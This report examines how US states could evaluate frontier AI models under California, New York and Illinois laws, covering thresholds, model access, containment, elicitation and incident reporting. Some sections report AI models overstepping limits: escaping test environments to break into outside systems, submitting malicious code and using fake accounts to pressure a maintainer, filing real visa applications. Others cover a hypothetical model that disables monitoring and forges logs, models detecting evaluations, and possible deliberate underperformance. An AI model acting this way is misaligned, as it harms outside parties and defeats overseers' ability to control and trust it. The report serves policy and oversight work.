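# How US States and Other Subnational Governments Can Build the Capacity to Evaluate Frontier AI

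## Frontier models, evaluations and the role of the states

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between September 2025 and July 2026, three US states (California, New York and Illinois) enacted laws that impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on the companies that develop them. Under such laws, state officials receive documents in which a company explains how dangerous its model might be, and someone has to judge whether the explanation is true and what to do if it is not. That requires people who know how to test AI models, whom state agencies have had little reason to hire until now.

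### What counts as a frontier model

The term "frontier model" has a loose sense and a legal one. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in 2024, uses it to mean the most capable foundation models. Foundation models are general-purpose models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can serve as the base for many applications.

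The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines frontier models by a numerical threshold that officials can check. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single calculation such as a multiplication. The count includes the original training run and any later training that adjusts the model's behaviour. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would reach the threshold in about 11.6 days. The bill places its heaviest duties on a "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

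Computing power is only a proxy for danger. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, pointed out that the latest models from China's DeepSeek fell below the law's computing threshold. Yet the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick out of their safeguards, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had listed a DeepSeek model among their examples of the frontier. More efficient training methods could widen the gap between the two definitions. From 2027 the California Department of Technology must report each year on whether the thresholds need updating, a task that requires technical judgement.

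SB 53 also fixes what the worry is about. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve one of these:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or conduct such as murder or theft, that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
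- the model's escape from the control of its developer or user

The California Legislature excluded information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. Showing that a model knows a lot of virology is therefore not enough. An evaluation has to measure how much the model adds to what a person could do without it, which Bommasani and colleagues call the marginal risk.

### Reading, auditing and testing

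If a developer says its new model cannot materially help an untrained person make a biological weapon, a state could check that claim by reviewing the developer's documents, auditing the developer, or evaluating the model. These methods could give different results.

A document review checks whether the developer's published account is coherent. The reviewer looks at whether the company defines the level of biological ability it would regard as dangerous, whether it reports a test against that level, and whether its conclusion follows from the result. Real statements are usually less definite than the one in the example. Bommasani and colleagues cite an April 2025 OpenAI document which says that several biology tests put its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A month later Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to its Claude Opus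 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A trained reader would notice that "could not rule out" describes the limits of the tests as much as the abilities of the model.

An audit compares what the developer did with a stated standard. If the developer has promised that outside biologists will test every new model before release, the auditor asks for the contracts, the dates, the test logs and the record of the release decision. The auditor might never use the model. A clean result means the developer kept its promise, but does not establish whether the promise was good enough.

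A model evaluation is a structured test of the model itself. Some evaluations are exams, and Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on one. Others are experiments in which one group of novices plans a task with the model's help while a second group uses only a search engine. These experiments measure more directly how much AI adds to a person's abilities, but there was no common standard for measuring this when Bommasani and colleagues wrote, and they called evaluation techniques in general "nascent and ad hoc". A high exam score does not prove that a novice would succeed in a laboratory, and a low score may only mean that the testers failed at elicitation, the work of drawing out everything a model can do. Bommasani and colleagues also mention new evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test could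 understate the harm they might do in use.

A developer can therefore pass an audit with a dangerous model if it ran weak tests as promised, or fail because it skipped a promised test, even if its model is harmless. This matters particularly in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a requirement that developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, which does not by itself involve any testing.

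### Five levels of capacity

What a state can do with a developer's claim depends on its staff and their powers. This ranges from reading the claim to ordering a remedy, and each level requires expertise that the previous one does not.

1. **Read.** Officials can follow a developer's documents and tell what the company has committed itself to and what it has left vague. They need the vocabulary of the field, enough statistics to interpret a test score and, for the weapon example, some acquaintance with biosecurity.

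2. **Question.** Officials can put follow-up questions that a company cannot answer with generalities. Which version of the model did the biologists test? How many attempts did it get? This adds a knowledge of how tests go wrong, and a lawyer who knows which answers the state may demand.

3. **Commission.** The state pays an outside evaluator to test the model. Someone on the state's side has to specify the version, decide whether the safeguards stay on, settle beforehand what result would count as alarming, and recognise poor work when it arrives.

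4. **Run.** The state's own staff test the model. This adds engineers skilled in elicitation, specialists in the hazard, computing power and a secure place to work. A state at this level can repeat a developer's test or try one that the developer did not think of.

5. **Order a remedy.** Officials can require a change because of what a test showed, such as a delayed release or a stronger safeguard. They need to judge which change would reduce the danger, and they need administrative lawyers, along with testers who can defend their methods against the developer's own experts.

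Commissioning outside evaluations is a harder solution to the shortage of experts than it appears. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company left test machines connected to the internet when both parties believed they were sealed off, and neither noticed for months. If a leading developer can lose track of what its contractor has set up, a state agency with one or two technical employees probably can too.

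Legal power and technical skill also grow separately, so a state may have part of a higher level without the levels below it. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that makes a false or misleading statement. But SB 53 excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. To win a case over the biological-weapon claim, the state would have to show what a reasonable developer should have known about its model, and that may require testing the model. Even a successful case would lead to a fine for the statement, not an order to change the model.

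### Why the states are acting

Geography partly explains this. Governor Gavin Newsom's office counted 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in California (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). Singer and Phillips-Robins identify California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers by law.

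The federal government has not passed such a law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would displace stronger state laws. The White House has instead relied on agreements with companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. The underlying accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that missed the deadline would break no law.

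There are also doubts about the federal testers. According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), staff at the federal centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), were reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. State politicians have made federal inaction part of their case. When Newsom signed a California bill on private AI assessors in September 2026, its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, said that Washington was "unable or unwilling" to take the lead (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

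On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and announced on July 30 that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company considers its cases closer to an operational failure than to a model pursuing aims of its own. Its account supports that reading, because the test instructions had told the models that they had no internet access. For a state government, it may matter more that the two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not detected the intrusions. The evidence was in Anthropic's logs, and the public learned of it because the company checked them and chose to publish what it found.

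States reacted quickly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that fifteen Republican attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken the law and instructed it to keep its records. This shows that states have the capacity to question a developer, which took legal skill. Understanding the records would also take technical skill.

Governments face a problem of timing that Bommasani and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", a term they borrow from an international scientific report on AI safety. If a government acts early, on thin evidence, its measures may prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have occurred, or a sudden jump in model capabilities may have made it too late to prevent. The dilemma is sharpest for the most serious risks. In 2025 the evidence of harm was well established for scams, biased outputs and privacy violations,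 but still partial for biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Expert estimates of when such dangers might arrive ranged from a few months to decades.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed to ease the dilemma with policies that generate evidence, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and incident reporting, under the motto "trust but verify". In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) interpret SB 53 as taking this approach, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence behind it, and government bodies checking their claims. The state can start relying on disclosures as soon as companies publish them, but to verify them it needs evaluators it can employ, hire or borrow. Singer, Bateman and colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen its means of evaluation. Until it does, SB 53 will mostly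 produce developers' own accounts of the evidence.

### The laws in order

Seven measures supply most of the evidence on how states are going about this.

- **Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205):** signed in May 2024, with a start date that slipped from February to June 30, 2026, as Lowenstein Sandler recounts; repealed and replaced on May 14, 2026.
- **SB 1047, California:** a broader bill on frontier models, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024.
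- **SB 53, California:** signed on September 29, 2025, the first state law aimed at catastrophic risk from frontier models.
- **RAISE Act, New York:** first signed on December 19, 2025, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026); final version signed on March 27, 2026, and in force from January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
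- **Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Illinois:** signed on July 6, 2026; in force from January 1, 2027, with audits from January 1, 2028, by the dates in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).
- **SB 813, California:** signed on September 9, 2026; a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the terms for designating private assessors, under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).
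- **AB 1405, California:** enacted the same day; a public registry of AI auditors is due by January 1, 2029, as CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) records.

Lawyers disagree about how consistent the frontier laws are. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws similar enough to serve as a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. Even if Davis Wright Tremaine is right, three governments will each have to decide whether the same developer has met that standard.

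Cities and counties have much less room to regulate frontier AI. SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois reserves AI regulation to the state. Lawyers call it preemption when the law of a higher level of government displaces that of a lower one.

Colorado's law differs from the others because it did not concern frontier models. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) summarises it as covering the use of AI in important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education and housing. A simple program that ranks job applicants raises no questions about weapons or loss of control, but a state that regulates one still needs people who can tell whether a company's account of its software is accurate, and it needs them in place when the law starts.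 Colorado gave itself two years, then repealed the law only weeks before the start date (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The act is therefore evidence about the period between signing a technically demanding law and being ready to enforce it, which New York and Illinois are in now, but not about how well state staff would have judged the technology.

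## What a government needs in order to test a frontier model

Suppose a developer tells a state that its next model could not carry out a major cyberattack on its own. To test this claim themselves, officials have to choose a precise threat, set a threshold, get access to the model, draw out its full ability, compare that with human ability, interpret the result and write a finding. A mistake at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe.

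### The threat and the threshold

"Cyberattack" is too broad a category to test. The team first has to write a scenario that specifies who uses the model, what kind of network they attack, what tools and money they have, and how the attack would cause more than $1 billion in damage, one of the harm thresholds in SB 53. Writing it requires someone who has attacked or defended real networks and, if the target is a water utility, an engineer who knows how its control systems fail. A team without these people will probably test whatever is easy to score, such as textbook hacking puzzles. A biological scenario would require virologists and people with laboratory experience instead, so a state cannot hire one set of specialists for every threat.

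The threshold is the result that would count as alarming. The team should set it before the test, because people who have already seen a result can usually find a reason to accept it.

Wording a threshold is hard even for the companies. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, used the same definition and concluded from the public version of a METR investigation that Anthropic had probably crossed it already.

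A state could choose a threshold that is easier to measure, such as the model taking control of three out of ten replica utility networks with no human help after the first instruction. It would still need a specialist to justify choosing three rather than two. The state could avoid that argument by using the developer's threshold, but developers revise theirs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, for example, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

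### Three kinds of access

**The public interface** is what any customer uses. A state can buy this access, but the model comes with safeguards that block many dangerous requests. If the model refuses to attack the replica network, the team learns something about the safeguards but very little about the model's ability. An attacker who bypassed the safeguards or stole the model would not face that refusal.

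**A version without safeguards** has to come from the developer, who can decline to provide it. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic released the model in September after giving it only to American vetting organisations. It was the first time the company had bypassed the institute (AISI), the British government's testing body, which tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2. But if one of the world's best-regarded government testers can miss a release, a state that relies on developers' goodwill should expect to miss several.

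**Internal records** include test logs, training details and staff accounts of how the company uses the model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it sent the company a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident in its measurements, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

Asking for records can also reveal things the developer does not know. Anthropic's July search of its test runs found the three intrusions into outside systems but missed a set of runs that contained a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic found those runs in August while assembling files to share with METR. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first automated scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. A person reading one flagged transcript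 a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years. A state with a right to records therefore needs engineers who can search them by machine, and someone who can tell when the search has missed a category.

### Keeping the test contained

A model that has no safeguards and is told to attack a network is itself a hazard. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a standard exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it usually did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting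 it. AISI found no real-world harm. It has since rebuilt much of its security and monitoring, and it no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests.

AISI is a specialist national body. A state office that made the same choice with less experience could cause an incident that it would then have to investigate. At a minimum, the office needs one engineer to build sealed test environments, another to try to break out of them, and someone to monitor each run live with the authority to stop it. It also has to protect the model from theft, along with its own test questions, which can end up in the training data of later models if they leak.

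### Drawing out the model's ability

A model rarely performs at its best in the first minutes of a test. Testers improve its performance through elicitation, which means giving it suitable tools, rewriting confusing instructions, allowing many attempts, paying for long runs and sometimes training it further on the task. The engineers who do this need recent practice with closely related models, since techniques that worked on one generation may not work on the next.

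Anthropic's work on HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, gives an idea of the cost. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack, found by researchers using Claude Mythos Preview, that significantly weakens the scheme. *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of model use. A tester with $10,000 to spend might well have concluded that the model could not find such an attack, and the records of that shorter test would not have revealed the mistake.

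HAWK also shows why money cannot replace subject knowledge. The attack cut the scheme's key strength in half, which is a far greater loss than it sounds to a layperson. Strength is measured in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a scheme from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work from 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion. A team without a cryptographer might not have known which scheme to attack, whether the attack was correct or how serious it was.

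The cost of using models may also tempt governments to accept gifts from AI companies. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says that OpenAI and Anthropic will support a new government biosecurity laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models. A state evaluator that took such credits would depend on the companies' support to test their models thoroughly.

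### Comparing the model with people

If the model breaks into four of the ten replica networks, officials still need to know whether a competent criminal could do the same without it. The right comparison for an attack the model carries out alone is a skilled professional working on the same network, while an amateur helped by the model should be compared with a similar amateur who uses a search engine instead.

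METR has the best-known human baseline. It pays people to complete tasks and records how long they take. It then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people as skilled professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. They start each task without background knowledge of the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work for a new hire. Someone who already knew the system might finish much sooner. For the water utility, an insider and an outside hacker would therefore be very different baselines.

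Human baselines become more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

Time horizons are also imprecise. METR averages the times of the people who succeeded and treats the result as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 20 hours could be anywhere from about 9 to 46. Counting the failed human attempts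 would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend is good enough for planning, but a legal duty that began at exactly 20 hours would depend on a much less certain number.

Equal ratios between time horizons may not mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between two and thirty minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A state needs at least one statistician who would notice this before an official bases a rule on the numbers.

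### Why a negative result is weak evidence

One successful break-in proves that a model can do it, but a failed attempt shows only that the model didn't succeed that time, with the tools and budget it had. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. After n failures in a row, this upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so it takes about 300 failures to bring it down to 1%. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of runs. At that rate, a five-run test would miss the behavior about 31% of the time.

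More runs do not help if the elicitation was poor, because each run repeats the same mistake. They also do not help if the benchmark, the fixed set of tasks, has become too easy for the model. A test can show that a model is below a dangerous level only if it contains tasks that the model fails. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind its original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a larger set of 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took eight hours or longer.

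*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports time horizons of up to 27 hours, measured by November on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. It estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase in a year. If that trend continued, a state that bought a test set ten times as hard as it needed would have to replace it after a year. The METR researchers also found that capabilities were getting harder to measure.

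Part of the difficulty is that the abilities easiest to test are those a computer can mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes weaker results on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. It also mentions an OpenAI report that the company's models did worse on real work from employees than on METR's original, more checkable tasks. Such tests can therefore overstate what a model would do in practice. In the utility scenario, the team would have to ask whether its replica was tidier than a real network and, if so, whether that made the model look more or less capable.

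Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. This result does not establish that the model changed its behaviour.

Anthropic's investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored whether awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The essay objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without that estimate, an official cannot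 correct a test result for the effect.

Even experts with full access to a model can disagree about what its test results mean. After the AISI incident, newer models behaved better in follow-up tests than Mythos 5 had. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed over whether this was because of better training or because the models were aware of being evaluated. A state with access only to the public interface would have no way to tell which explanation was right.

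Whether a model recognises a test matters most for tests of behaviour, but it can also spoil a test of ability, since the model might deliberately do badly. In its GPT-5 evaluation, METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning. The review suggested that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and caught many cases of cheating. This check works only while a model's written reasoning accurately reflects its plans. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's pre-release testing that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than expected.

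### Writing a finding that survives a challenge

If the model failed all its attempts on the replica networks, a defensible report would state that result along with the model's version, the state of its safeguards, the number of attempts, the budget for each, the threshold and the date on which the team set it. It would also explain how the team tried to detect deliberate underperformance. The evidence would not support the broader claim, which the developer would like, that the model cannot attack a water utility. A second analyst who was not involved in the test should be able to reproduce the main result from the logs. Evaluators have begun to standardise this work. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) covers STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations, and AEF-1, which deals with evaluators' independence, access and transparency.

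Confidential evidence makes a test's findings harder to defend in court. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but kept the right to redact non-public information. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where they have to take METR's word. A judge reviewing an order to delay a product would probably want to see the evidence itself, so before the test starts, a state needs a lawyer to settle how a court might see it without the public seeing it.

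### What five, twenty or a hundred people could do

A state can use Britain's spending as one yardstick. HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for AISI in October 2026, but did not specify a number of posts or an annual figure. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the sum to $161 million. If one employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads, the increase alone would pay for 100 people for a little over five years.

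How much a team could do depends on assumptions that no state has yet tested:

- Six developers each release four frontier models a year, which makes 24 releases.
- Each evaluator has 40 working weeks a year for evaluations.
- Reviewing a developer's documents and sending questions takes 4 person-weeks per release.
- Specifying, supervising and checking an outside evaluation takes 16 person-weeks.
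- Repeating an existing test on a new model takes 20 person-weeks.
- A full evaluation of one threat, with all the steps above, takes 100 person-weeks, or ten people for ten weeks.
- One person in a team of five, eight in a team of twenty and forty in a team of a hundred work on security, computing, law, management and new tests.

Ten people is in line with METR's November update, which credits eleven contributors, and AISI's monitoring study, which lists eight authors, though these counts do not show how much time each person spent.

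| Team | Person-weeks for evaluation | Possible work in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 160 | Review all 24 releases; commission 4 outside evaluations |
| 20 | 480 | Review all 24; repeat an existing test on 4; fully evaluate 3 for one threat |
| 100 | 2,400 | Review all 24; repeat an existing test on all 24; carry out 18 full evaluations |

The team of five can choose threats, adapt someone else's thresholds and try the public interface. It should not handle a model that lacks safeguards, because one person cannot build a sealed environment, attack it and watch it around the clock. Twenty people can perform every step, but in only one field, so a team of cyber specialists would have to send a biological question elsewhere. A hundred people could cover three threats, but their 18 full evaluations would then cover only six releases. Covering all 24 releases for three threats would take about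 300 people.

The estimate of 100 person-weeks is the weakest assumption. If the true number is 50, a team of twenty could complete six full evaluations instead of three. If it is 200, the team could complete only one. AI may reduce the number, because models are already good at programming test environments and searching logs. They have been much less useful for deciding what to test. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, although newer models such as Opus 5.5 now score "borderline above the bar" on such tasks.

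Extra staff might not solve the timing problem. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at the start of September 2026, and by November 12 outsiders were analysing the published safety tests of Mythos 5.2. A state that began a ten-week evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on the day of its release would have finished at about the time Mythos 5.2 replaced it. To report on a model while people are still using it, a state would need access before release, or a test it had built and rehearsed on the model's predecessor.

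## What information and access state law gives an evaluator

Under the three state frontier laws, a state evaluator starts with documents written by the developer. The developer publishes some of these, sends others to officials in confidence, and files a short report if something goes badly wrong. None of the laws expressly gives officials the right to test a model, before or after its release.

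### What developers publish and file

The California, New York and Illinois laws share most of their wording. *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, reproduces the enacted California text. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines and in what officials can add later.

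| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
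| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Rulemaking | Only to accept federal incident rules as a substitute | General, including further reporting duties | No general power; the agency sets the registration form |
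| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual incident report | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 | January 1, 2029 |
| Express power to demand internal records or test a model | None | None | None, though officials can request redacted audit reports |

The most important public document is the frontier AI framework, in which a large frontier developer explains how it manages catastrophic risk. It must cover ten subjects, including the company's danger thresholds, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company must follow its framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Officials can enforce the framework, but the company writes it and can make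 its commitments vague enough to meet easily. New York's wording is slightly stricter because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois only require them to describe how they approach it. A New York official could therefore argue that two paragraphs of generalities do not comply.

Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new model. All frontier developers must list basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. The laws do not require these summaries to give the number of attempts, the budget for each attempt or the tools the model had. Without those details, a reader cannot tell whether a poor result reflects the model's limits or a weak test. Illinois requires the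 summaries in a machine-readable format, which will make them easier to compare.

The laws do not require a transparency report for a model that a company keeps for its own staff, because they define deployment as making a model available to a third party. The only information the state routinely receives about such a model is a confidential summary of "any assessment" of the catastrophic risk from its internal use, not the assessment itself.

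Officials learn even less about the technology from registration. In New York and Illinois, a large frontier developer has to file a statement with its names, addresses, major owners and three contacts. The contacts would help an official reach the company outside business hours. Under both laws, the statement must also contain all the information the receiving office requires, so an office could try to add a list of models and their versions. A developer might object that the legislature had already settled the contents.

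New York's rulemaking clause is the most promising route to better evidence. It allows the office to consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could use it to require reports of test settings or of what went wrong. Using the clause to require access to a model without safeguards would be harder, because the clause is about reporting and publishing information.

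Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the million-dollar penalties in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue.

### One incident, from discovery to the legislature

Suppose that on March 1, 2027, staff at a large frontier developer in San Francisco find that a model they use for programming has switched off a monitoring tool and written false log entries to hide it. Nobody was testing the model for this behaviour. The company first has to decide whether it has a critical safety incident, which under SB 53 means one of four things:

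- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

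Only the last could apply, and only if the false logs demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk. The company itself decides whether they do. If it decides they do not, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that the question arose.

If the company decides that they do, it has until March 16 to tell Cal OES. The report has to contain the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company doesn't have to attach the logs. It may amend the report if it learns more later, but it doesn't have to.

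New York would probably learn about the event in San Francisco first, and California could learn about it twelve days later. New York gives the developer 72 hours to report once it has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so in this case the report could be due by March 4. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, with a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened, before legislative leaders secured the stricter rule.

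If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which might be a local police department with no AI staff.

Cal OES has to review the report, but SB 53 does not define a review, require an investigation or oblige the company to answer further questions. The office may forward the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law's redaction clause covers documents that developers publish, not incident reports. But the form is so short that a company can leave out a detail it wants to protect.

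Legislators would normally read about the incident in anonymised, aggregated form in the Cal OES annual report of January 2028. The office must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets or security. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so it may be hard to describe a single incident usefully without identifying the company. The public could not obtain the original report under the state's public records law, because SB 53 exempts it.

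### Whether the 2026 escapes were reportable

SB 53 was already in force in the summer of 2026, when AI agents left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said the most prominent case, in which OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

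The statute largely supports them. Two of the four definitions require death or injury and a third requires a catastrophe, so a computer break-in that causes none of these can qualify only under the fourth, deception of the developer. It is less clear whether this break-in meets that definition. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was running internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards when its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems.

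The exception for evaluations might not protect OpenAI, since it covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and this test was designed to measure hacking. But exploiting a flaw in a sealed environment is not necessarily deception. To determine whether the agents deceived OpenAI, an official would need to read what they wrote and did, and SB 53 does not give Cal OES a right to those records.

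The other cases are further from the definition:

- **Anthropic's intrusions into outside organisations.** The test instructions described the machines as offline, and a model that attacks what it takes to be a practice target is not obviously deceiving its developer.
- **Mythos 5 at the UK AI Security Institute.** The model's fake accounts were a deception, but of a software maintainer rather than of Anthropic.
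- **The visa applications.** Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and it filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August. The department processed none of them.

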